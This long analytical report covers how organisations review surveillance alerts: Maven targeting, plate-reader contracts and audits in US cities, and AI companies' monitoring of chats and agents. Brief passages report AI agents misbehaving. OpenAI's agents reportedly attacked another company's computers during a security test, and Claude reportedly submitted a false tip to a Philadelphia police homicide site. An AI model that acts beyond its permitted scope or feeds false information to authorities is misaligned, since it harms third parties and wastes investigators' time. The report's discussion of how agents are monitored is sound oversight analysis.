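Army leaders hoped to use the system to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split these equally, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. If two people checked every target, they would have 36 seconds.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the military struck 13,000 targets over 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, far below 1,000 an hour, so reviewers may have had much longer per target than the army's goal implies. The number of strikes does not show how many suggested targets reviewers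 rejected or how long their reviews took.

The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Many of them never review a target, so the military did not necessarily double its reviewers. Still, it is hard to describe Maven as simply replacing people. The software let a small cell do the work of a large one, and the military used it to strike more targets, faster, with more people involved across the organisation.

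Maven's contract ceiling also rose from $480 million in May 2024 to $1.3 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme with its own long-term funding, which makes the choice of software harder to reverse.

### Scarce attention as a privacy safeguard

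An unread alert, which this report has so far treated as a failure, can spare an innocent person a police stop when his face resembles someone's on a watchlist. Bankston and Soltani (2014) argue in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that the expense of surveillance has long protected privacy in this way, and that the law should respond when technology removes that protection.

Their essay starts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for four weeks took so many agents that police did it only in unusually important cases. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls such barriers structural privacy rights, which no one enacted and which a new device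 can quickly remove.

To give courts a rule they could apply, Bankston and Soltani propose that using a new surveillance technique violates a person's expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, if the technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They estimate that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour and that following someone secretly on foot takes about five agents, or $250 an hour. Doing so for 28 days would cost $168,000. Tracking a mobile phone costs between 0.015% and 1.9% as much as traditional tailing, according to a Forbes report quoted in Grits for Breakfast's *Costs of constant police surveillance plummet thanks to cell-phone tech* (2014).

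Bankston and Soltani's figures cover the cost of collecting locations but not the cost of reviewing them. In 2014 the cost of review still gave some protection, because somebody had to look at the data. Software that reviews alerts removes that protection too. In the invented city, automated review costs about one eighteenth as much as human review, which would meet the tenfold threshold. Bankston and Soltani limited their proposal to location tracking, though they hoped it would be useful for other techniques.

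*The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance*, an early response in The National Interest, accepted Bankston and Soltani's analysis and concluded that cost had become an afterthought in surveillance. Bankston and Soltani also discuss an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Paul Ohm that solving a crime should take about as long, on average, as it did in the past. Ohm's measure and the cost rule can give different results when reviewers are overwhelmed. If police collect ten times as much data but can't get through it, crimes may take as long to solve as ever, and Ohm's measure would require no new limits. The cost rule would require them, because the police could still use all that data against any one person they chose.

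That possibility is the main weakness of relying on scarce attention, which protects people only while nobody is interested in them. Scarce attention also protects the guilty along with the innocent, and an agency can direct it unfairly. A legal limit on what police may collect or search would be more dependable, and with one in place the city could hire reviewers or buy software without removing people's only protection.

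Sharing data weakens the protection further, because other agencies have their own staff to run searches. Petrovich (2026) reports in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* that a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, found 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches of the city's plate-reader cameras. Most of these searches may have had nothing to do with Pflugerville, if a single search covers every camera in a shared network, but a small police department's lack of time did not limit them.

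### Cities that cancelled their plate readers

Pflugerville cancelled its $87,500 contract with Flock Safety. Several other American cities ended theirs in 2026, often because of what outsiders could do with the data. Wylie's council voted 7–0 against renewing its contract. The mayor called the cameras "a great tool" for solving cases but objected to storing the data and sharing it with many other departments.

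The city council in Lynnwood, Washington, voted unanimously in February to cancel its Flock camera contract. *Lynnwood City Council cancels Flock camera contract* (My Lynnwood News) reports that two sheriff's offices from other states had searched the city's data and given "immigration" as the reason, despite promises that nobody would use the system for immigration enforcement. Councilmember Isabel Mata also complained that the council had not heard promptly about a data breach and that safeguards had failed.

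*Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council of Albany, California, went further and rejected a replacement contract with Motorola that would have reduced the number of cameras. The concerns were privacy and surveillance, particularly of immigrants. The rejection of a smaller system from another company suggests that the objection was to the technology and not only to Flock.

Elsewhere, councils had lost trust in how officials ran the system. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, one member voted no because the city had kept adding cameras while the council was still reviewing them, according to WOWO's *Fort Wayne City Council Votes Down Flock Camera Contract Renewal* (2026). Another decided that the cameras amounted to mass surveillance. The police replied that plate readers are valuable to investigators and that the city could use them responsibly with proper safeguards. According to Focal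 News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026), the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced in December that the city would not renew its contract, citing broken public trust and privacy concerns after a year of misuse allegations.

Plymouth, Minnesota, voted to end its contract with Flock over privacy and transparency, months after police there arrested someone because of a false stolen-car alert. CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock* reports that a person in another state had entered the plate incorrectly in a national database. Flock responded that an alert should be one part of an investigation, never the whole basis for a stop. San Diego has not decided yet, but McWhinney's (2026) *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* reports that a council committee voted unanimously in October to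 advance a proposal to cancel.

These votes show that a city can choose less surveillance even when its police want to keep the system and the cameras are cheap. But the councils cited privacy, data sharing, immigration enforcement and trust, not a shortage of people to check alerts, so the cancellations provide little evidence of how organisations respond to overload. The examples also include only cities that cancelled, and without a national count of renewals it is impossible to tell how unusual they are.

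## Monitoring the users and agents of an AI company

Unlike a city, which can cancel its contract for plate readers, a company that runs a chatbot can't avoid receiving its users' conversations, so it has to choose how many to check and who checks them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, far too many for human reviewers to read all their conversations.

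### How many people it would take

The rest of this estimate rests on assumptions. Suppose each user holds ten conversations a week, software flags one conversation in 10,000, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag:

1.2 billion × 10 / 10,000 = 1.2 million flags a week

1.2 million × 5 minutes = 100,000 hours a week

That is 40 hours of work a week for 2,500 people. If they spend only six hours a day on alerts, like the reviewers in the invented city, the company needs about 3,300. Reading every conversation at the same speed would take 25 million people.

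The number of reviewers needed depends most on the flag rate, which the company chooses when it sets the threshold. If the system flags one conversation in 100,000, 250 people could review them all, but if it flags one in 1,000, the work would take 25,000 people.

Five minutes may also be too short for a review. A reviewer checks a face match by comparing two pictures, but OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless until someone reads it alongside the user's other conversations. If a reviewer also had to read ten earlier chats at five minutes each, the work would take 27,500 people instead of 2,500.

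### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. The company looks for signs of trouble using classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises known files. When these tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, pass it on for closer study or ban the user, who can appeal.

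Investigators then assess the few most serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* draws on an arrest report from autumn 2026. According to that report, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, monitors chats for threatening phrases and content and sends the more severe ones to a human review team. In this case the team told the police, who arrested the woman at home.

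Anthropic has also described Clio, a tool that lets its staff study conversations without reading them one by one. Claude summarizes each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude titles the groups and arranges them under broader topics. Clio hides groups with too few users, and analysts browse the rest. In a test on invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time.

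That figure measures how well Clio describes what people talk about, not how often Anthropic misses a dangerous user. Clio can reveal a pattern that nobody had written a rule for, such as many accounts producing the same kind of spam. It is less suited to finding a person planning an attack alone, because that person may not belong to any group large enough to appear in its results.

In its account of its process, OpenAI doesn't say how many reviewers it has, how long they spend on each case or how often each stage makes errors. In a 2025 statement quoted by Futurism, the company wrote that "a small team" reviews threats to others. If that team had 50 people and had to handle the 1.2 million weekly flags in the example, it could check 1.5% of them. The real team may be larger, and the software may flag far less.

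European law requires more detail. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company uses both software and people, and it refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the statistics. The spreadsheets round any median time to act from 1 to 30 minutes down to "0 Hours", so a regulator could not use such an entry to tell a hurried decision from a careful one.

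Users can also raise alerts. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a September 2025 test in which researchers used a fictitious 13-year-old's account to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. Within two weeks OpenAI had replied once, without indicating which report it meant. The sample is small, and staff may have read reports that they never answered, but the user could not tell whether they had.

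### OpenAI's reports of child abuse

OpenAI publishes how many reports of child sexual abuse it sends to the CyberTipline. The figures for 2024 come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, those for 2025 from OpenAI, and those for 2026 from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
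| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold in the first year, partly because each report covered fewer items, and by another 69% in the second. In 2024 a typical report covered three or four images or other items, and a year later it covered one. The number of items rose 23-fold in that first year.

Even the number of items does not measure how much abuse there was. OpenAI may report the same image several times if it appears in different accounts, and it sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case. ChatGPT also gained users over these years. According to the same Ars Technica article, OpenAI said that it expanded its capacity to review and act on reports towards the end of 2024.

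That expansion counts against the idea that organisations do not increase their review capacity, though OpenAI did not say how much of the added capacity was human reviewers. It also shifted work to those who receive the company's reports. The 2026 figure amounts to about 700 reports a day from one company. If the recipients spent ten minutes on each, the work would occupy 19 people for six hours a day, before any investigation began.

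Many reports about AI are also hard to use. NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, counted more than 133,000 reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI but too little information to show how the AI was used. These came from the whole industry, and OpenAI's share is unknown.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two were relatives at the family home, and six, including five children, were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

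In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. *The Wall Street Journal* found that she had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated calling the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI then referred users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It concluded that this case did not meet that threshold, as The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reported. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

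This decision resulted from the rule the reviewers applied, not from a shortage of reviewers. The software raised the alert, people read it, and the case got far more attention than almost any alert in a bank or a police control room. But a plan that someone carries out eight months later is hardly imminent, so a careful reviewer could follow the rule exactly and still not call the police.

Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. They had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, so the call would have been one more warning about a person they knew, though it might have changed how they judged the earlier ones.

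Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, to explain the company's new criteria for police referrals. The criteria are more flexible than before, because a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, the means and the time of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police "if it were discovered today".

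News coverage, including Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026), emphasized that sentence. But O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had adopted them before the shooting. If so, the company already had a rule that would have sent the case to the police, but the case was closed. A looser rule applies only to new alerts unless somebody reopens the old ones. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, according to a statement from Solomon's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

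The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after the police released her name. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In September his office still thought it was too early to call OpenAI's measures sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was then reviewing the company's practices, a form of programme oversight that began only after people had died.

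British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and survivors and witnesses are suing as well. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company would not give the chats to the provincial government. The RCMP has stated that every company complied with the force's requests, which were separate from the province's, so both statements can be true. The public still has little direct evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers saw in June 2025, so it is hard to tell whether they misjudged it.

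### What a lower threshold costs the police

OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, *The Wall Street Journal* found. Some employees wanted to refer more, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that rate it would make more than 800 a year, which is more than 26 times the highest earlier figure. The two counts may not measure the same thing, and some of the increase may come from having more users.

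The table shows how much police work this creates, assuming each referral takes ten hours of an officer's time and an officer works 1,600 hours a year. The last row uses the invented figure of 1.2 million flags a week and assumes OpenAI refers one in every 1,000.

| Referrals by OpenAI | Number a year | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 15–30 | Less than one |
| Pace in the third quarter of 2026 | About 800 | 5 |
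| One flag in 1,000 | 62,400 | 390 |

The change after Tumbler Ridge looks manageable so far, because five officers is a small number across all the countries where people use ChatGPT. The lowest threshold, in the last row, would be much harder to manage. If 20 users a year would go on to attack someone, and that threshold caught all of them, the police would still investigate more than 3,000 people for each attacker.

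OpenAI's workload would hardly change from one row to the next, because its staff have to read the flagged conversations anyway. Referring a doubtful case may even take them less time than resolving it. A company that sets its threshold by the cost rule counts harm to itself, such as lost trust among users, but has no reason to count the officers' hours. Lawsuits over missed warnings make each miss more expensive for the company, which lowers its threshold further.

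Some referrals clearly concern serious threats. A Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI had written about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to Tom's Hardware. In San Francisco, Anthropic told police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, but the police did not arrest or charge him. Cases that end in an arrest are much more likely to reach the newspapers, so they cannot show what share of referrals was justified.

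The companies' transparency reports do not fill this gap, because they count government requests but not the cases the company refers on its own initiative. OpenAI received 309 government requests in the second half of 2025, not counting those under national security laws. Ten were emergency requests, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of them. In the next half-year it received 794 requests. Anthropic reported no emergency requests for the second half of 2025, and its count also leaves out its own referrals. A useful report would list how many cases the company referred, how many led to action and how many the police found baseless.

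OpenAI is also automating the steps before any referral. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs. It was also working on ways to intervene automatically, including ending some conversations in which the user fixates on violence. An innocent user affected by a mistake loses an answer or a conversation, which is far less harmful than a visit from armed police. But the software acts without human review, and users who are wrongly cut off, such as a novelist writing about a murder, may not bother to complain.

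### Agents as employees and as informants

AI companies also have to watch their own *agents*, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. One employee can start many agents, and they work through the night. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes one action a minute, they take 1.44 million actions a day. At ten seconds per action, reviewing them all would take 4,000 hours. The company would need 667 people, each reviewing for six hours a day, which would cancel much of the benefit of having the agents.

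In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers during a security test. OpenAI later said it aims to monitor all work in which its models are connected to tools. Only software can check everything at such volumes, so how much people will see remains unclear. If software flagged one action in 10,000 at the imaginary company, people would get 144 alerts a day. Four reviewers could handle these alerts if each took ten minutes.

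The people who remain judge the alerts that the software passes on, reconstruct what happened after an incident, and decide which tasks an agent may do without asking first. They rely on the software to judge everything else, and language models dismissed many real attacks in the computer-security trials described earlier.

A company can reasonably set a much lower alert threshold for its agents than for its users, because an agent has no privacy to protect and the company can halt it while someone reviews the alert. A false alert delays the agent's work but doesn't send police to anyone's home. Deadlines discourage the company from halting agents, and this pressure grows as it gives them more of its work.

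Agents can also add to other people's review queues. In 2026 Claude submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. A spam filter removed it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). But if agents start sending tips in large numbers, the police will have to make such filters stricter, which would make them more likely to discard tips from real witnesses.

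### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies also supply models that other organisations use to watch people. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. Bankston and Soltani argued that the cost of surveillance used to protect people, and Amodei's argument is close to theirs but concerns the cost of analysis.

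The department answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. It also said that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. There is a good case for that position too, because voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither has much control over the terms a company writes into its contracts.

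Both sides claimed to oppose mass surveillance, so the dispute was about what "lawful" covers. If an agency may legally buy location records and have a model search them, then permission for every lawful use allows something very similar to what Anthropic wanted to prohibit. Congress could resolve this by restricting such purchases, and the restriction would apply to every supplier.

In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had to find other models for Maven.

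A supplier's refusal therefore has limited effect when the customer can use another supplier. Even a supplier that gets such a clause may struggle to enforce it, because on a classified network it might not see what the customer asks the model to do. It would have to rely on the customer's records and on whoever has the authority to inspect them.

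## Auditing the programme and the alerts nobody saw

An audit of a surveillance programme should establish what happened to its alerts, including those that nobody opened, and whether people with access to the data used it properly. Auditors need a complete list of alerts before they can draw a sample, so they start by counting:

1. Count the alerts, and count separately the different people, cars or accounts that triggered them.
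2. Draw a random sample of reviewed alerts and trace each one to its outcome, using records that the reviewer did not write.
3. Draw another random sample from the alerts that software closed, a cap suppressed or nobody opened.
4. Give reviewers cases with known answers and count their mistakes.
5. Check who searched the stored data, and whether the case they named justified the search.
6. Report the results to a body that can stop the programme from growing.

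Los Angeles and Oakland each published an audit of their number-plate cameras in 2026, and each covers part of this list.

### Two months of alerts in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025. The commission oversees the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), which has plate readers inside about 1,500 police cars, on the roofs of 140 cars, on 298 poles and on seven trailers. Together they read plates 210,568,103 times in the two months, or about 3.5 million times a day.

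Only the Axon cameras inside police cars have records of what officers did about an alert. These cameras raised about 50,180 alerts on 5,911 different plates, an average of more than eight per plate. Many were duplicates, because several cars would drive to the same scene and each would read the same plate.

The plate reads come from every camera, but the alerts come only from those inside the cars. Dividing the alerts by the reads gives one alert per 4,200 reads, but the true rate could be much higher. Dividing the arrests or the mistakes by the reads would be wrong for the same reason. The LAPD would have to publish the number of reads for the in-car cameras alone before anyone could calculate these rates.

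| What the inspector general found | Number |
|---|---|
| "No action taken", or no entry | 4,575 |
| An entry that did not match what happened | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Vehicles found not to be stolen | 161 |
| Stolen plates recovered from other vehicles | 24 |
| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops |
| Pursuits | 9 |

The rows add up to more than 5,911, so some must overlap or count different things. The inspector general warned that the data do not completely or accurately measure what officers did.

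The largest row is the least informative, because the software enters "no action taken" whenever an officer doesn't choose an action from the menu. The 4,575 entries include officers who decided against acting, as well as officers who were rushing to an emergency, could not turn round safely or were out of the car and never heard the alert. An auditor could trace a random 300 of these entries through the cars' locations and video. If half of the officers in the sample had been busy with another call, the share across all 4,575 entries would probably be between 44% and 56%. The inspector general did trace the stops that led to arrests, using body-camera recordings and written reports.

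Of the 498 alerts that ended with a car either recovered or found not to be stolen, 161, or about a third, involved cars found not to be stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes all 161 as stops of innocent people. However, the inspector general counted alerts, and some officers may have discovered the error by checking the record before they stopped anyone. A mistaken stop could have been dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used high-risk tactics, which typically means calling for reinforcements, drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car.

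The audit appeared just as the LAPD's agreement with Flock was expiring. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* cautions against blaming the 161 cases on Flock alone. The cases came from Axon's in-car system, so they can't be used to estimate how often Flock's own cameras lead to such mistakes.

The LAPD also did little to check who searched its stored plate records. Its policy requires periodic audits, but its Audit Division had issued only one report, in 2022. Technology staff check officers' search terms every month but do not document these checks. The checks are meant to test whether officers follow procedure, not to find misconduct. Fifteen other Californian police agencies share the LAPD's data, but the LAPD does not regularly inspect their searches.

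According to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses*, the auditor had already raised this concern in 2020, when it told the LAPD to make sure its search logs were complete and accurate enough to audit. The department replied in 2021 by citing an order to keep a database of searches. In 2026 the inspector general found that officers could still type case details in almost any format, which made misuse much harder to detect.

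### The recommendations and the LAPD's response

The Office of the Inspector General recommended that the LAPD add no plate readers and sign no new contracts for them until the public has commented and the department has reassessed its suppliers and data practices. If the department keeps using the technology, the commission should approve a formal contract with every supplier, with enforceable rules on security, privacy, access, storage and auditing. The department should also audit access every year, warn staff that misuse can lead to discipline, and adopt a standard way of recording every stop that begins with an alert.

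The LAPD replied that the 161 cases generally resulted from late record updates "outside of the Department's control", for example when another police force or a car's owner was slow to clear a plate. That is plausible, because although entries that the LAPD adds by hand to its own list expire after three days, the county sheriff's have no automatic expiry date, and entries on California's list stay until the agency that made them removes them. The department could test its explanation by tracing each of the 161 plates to the agency responsible. Even if every late update came from elsewhere, the LAPD would still decide how thoroughly its officers check a record before a stop.

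At a commission meeting on 14 July, LAPD officials defended the cameras as a proven tool and promised more transparent agreements with suppliers, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The commission approved all the recommendations. Days earlier, the department had announced that it would not renew its agreement with Flock, and it was already renegotiating (Rogelberg, 2026).

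### How many closed alerts to check

A sample of a few hundred cases is enough when mistakes are common. U.S. Bank's below-the-line tests needed only small samples, because about half of the transactions just under its caps were reportable. Oakland's police could check 300 of the stolen-car and stolen-plate matches they have switched off to see how many of the records were still correct. When mistakes are rare, a sample may contain none, and the auditor has to work out how much that proves.

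Suppose a share p of all closed alerts should have stayed open. The chance that n random checks find no mistake is (1 − p)^n. Auditors commonly want 95% confidence, so they look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is:

p ≈ 3 / n

A sample of 300 with no errors rules out an error rate above about 1%, and a sample of 3,000 with no errors rules out one above 0.1%.

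In the invented city, software that loses 2% of correct alerts makes 0.72 mistakes in the 3,027 alerts it closes each day, or about 0.024%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes, auditors have to check:

3 / 0.000238 ≈ 12,600 closed alerts

At 3 minutes each, this takes 630 hours, or 105 days of work for one reviewer. Checking a sample of 1,000 takes much less time, but even if the sample contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, about nine alerts a day would be wrongly closed, a quarter of the city's 36 correct ones.

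The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every correct alert they check. If they miss 30% of them, as radiologists did with rare cancers, they need to check about 18,000 alerts.

Testing the software on alerts known to be correct would take less work. The city could put photographs of volunteers on the watchlist, have them walk past the cameras, and count how many of the resulting alerts the software closes. If it closes none of 150, it probably closes no more than 2% of correct alerts, and the test produces less than eight hours of review work. The test needs many different volunteers, because one man walking past 150 times would mostly test whether the software recognises him. Volunteers may also be easier to recognise than wanted people, whose photographs may be old, so the city should still sample real closures.

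That sample should include closed alerts from every camera and of every type. If a badly placed camera produces 1% of the closed alerts, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten from that camera.

Auditors can test the reviewers in the same way, with planted cases like the ones airports use. If reviewers dismiss 30 of 100 planted correct alerts, their true miss rate is probably between 21% and 40%. Someone outside the team should choose the cases and keep the answers, because a supervisor who is accountable for the result has a reason to pick easy ones.

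None of these samples includes targets that never raised an alert. To find some of those, police can take stolen cars that they recovered by other means and check whether a camera had photographed them but misread their plates.

### Oakland's audit of 496 searches

Officers can also misuse stored plate records without any alert. The Los Angeles Times' *Mayor says LAPD should stop using Flock devices* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 50 cases in which law enforcement officials were accused of misusing the cameras, mostly to stalk former partners or others.

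Oakland's rules require a yearly audit of such searches. According to the papers of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, the police drew 500 searches at random from 2025 and removed four that the software had run automatically. They checked two fields in the remaining 496. Officers had entered a report or incident number in 488 of them (98%) and a crime in all 496.

The second result may reflect the form's design more than the officers' conduct. Officers now have to choose the crime from a menu before the software will run a search. Oakland's police say the menu dates from December 2024, so it would have been in place for the whole audited year, but Flock Safety told Californian agencies that it introduced the requirement in December 2025.

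Neither field shows whether the search was justified. The ACLU reports that officers elsewhere could once enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason, and that the menu only gives them a list of acceptable answers.

A former Milwaukee officer secretly used Flock to look up his partner's location 124 times, according to court documents described by WKBW. Suppose an Oakland officer did the same within a year. Oakland's police ran 1,672 searches in 30 days, which is about 20,000 a year, so a random sample of 496 from that year would contain about three of his searches on average and would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. But his searches would pass the audit if he had entered a genuine report number and picked a crime from the menu.

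To catch him, an auditor would have to open the case file and see whether it gives any reason to look for that car. At ten minutes per search, checking all 496 would take about 83 hours. An auditor with less time would learn more from opening 100 files than from checking 496 forms.

The police also checked the training records of 25 users and found that all 25 had completed the course. By the same formula, up to 12% of the roughly 350 users could still be untrained.

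The audit covered only Oakland's own users, although dozens of other agencies can search the city's plate records. The police reasoned that an agency's searches met the city's rules once it had signed a form promising to search only when it needed to.

San Francisco's experience suggests that a signature is not enough. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a routine audit in May 2026 found 299 searches that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, an in-state agency, had run for federal or out-of-state agencies. State law prohibits such sharing. An auditor who looked only at the name of the agency running the search would have seen nothing wrong. KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) reports that even after the audit, the city's police chief said he did not know which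 searches had produced a match.

Oakland had listed the same centre among the agencies it shared data with in 2024. On 4 June the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission voted 5–0 to accept the police report, which mentioned no known violations. San Francisco announced its findings 13 days later, and the commission put the allegations against the centre on its July agenda.

### Software that audits the searches

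Flock sells cities the cameras and also supplies a tool, Audit Assistance, for catching people who misuse them. According to Security Systems News, the tool looks for searches that differ from an agency's usual pattern. When it flags a user, it locks the account until an administrator has reviewed the searches. About a third of Flock's customers had turned it on by August 2026, when the company announced that every customer would have to use it by the end of the year. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* reports that officers will also have to enter a case code for their searches.

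The tool can examine every search year-round, which no human auditor could do. It should be good at catching someone who repeatedly looks up the same car. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three former deputies, whom his office then arrested on suspicion of tracking people they knew. People can find such cases too. Biometric Update describes an internal audit of repeated searches in Albany, Georgia, that ended in the arrest of five former police officers.

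These arrests show that the tool can catch some misuse, though they don't show how much it misses. The ACLU points out that nobody has independently evaluated it. An outside expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the tool should not replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

Like any system that compares behaviour with a baseline, the tool can also miss misuse. A single improper search can look ordinary, and if many officers in a department misuse the cameras, the misuse becomes part of the baseline. Each flag is also another alert to review. If the tool flagged 1% of Oakland's searches, an administrator would get about four flags a week, which is manageable. But the administrator may be the officer's friend or superior, and people outside the department might not see the decision.

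Flock has lost contracts over scandals involving officers who stalked people, so it has a good reason to catch them, but it has less reason to look for faults in its own conduct. The Illinois secretary of state audited a sample of 12 police agencies and found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras on Illinois roads. Flock denied breaking state law but paused its trials with federal agencies and acknowledged that its controls on federal users had been inadequate. A tool that looks for unusual behaviour by a police department's officers is unlikely to flag access that Flock itself has granted.

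It also might not notice a customer's wrong settings. In Dayton, Ohio, a police commander turned on automatic sharing without setting up the approvals that the city required. Outside agencies then ran about 7,100 searches for immigration-related reasons on networks that could include Dayton's cameras. Another officer discovered the problem when he took over the unit and noticed that access was much wider than he expected.

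A city can test the tool much as it would test software that closes alerts. Staff could run 60 improper searches for colleagues' cars, with those colleagues' permission. If the tool flags all 60, it probably misses no more than 5% of searches of that kind. The city should also be able to export the complete search log so that someone outside Flock can analyse it.

Software can audit alert reviewers in a similar way, for example by flagging a person who dismisses 100 alerts in a row after ten seconds each. This takes little work and covers every reviewer, but it measures speed, not accuracy. A reviewer who knows the rule can avoid being flagged by leaving each alert open for a minute while doing something else. Managers still need planted cases to learn whether the decisions are right.

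### Who can stop the programme

In Los Angeles, the commission approved a pause on new plate-reader contracts in July, but by early October it had approved a ten-year, $235 million deal with Axon that included hundreds of plate readers. The pause was supposed to last until the public had commented. The inspector general held a hearing on 30 July, as announced in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Public Listening Session* (2026), so the commission could argue that it had met at least that condition.

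The city council voted 10–4 to send the contract back to the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's $235-million deal with license plate reader company put on hold* (2026). Three weeks later, council members tried to send back a pilot that would put hundreds of Axon readers on streetlights. The vote was 9–6 for sending it back, one short of the ten votes needed, so the pilot could go ahead, according to Rainey's *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* (2026).

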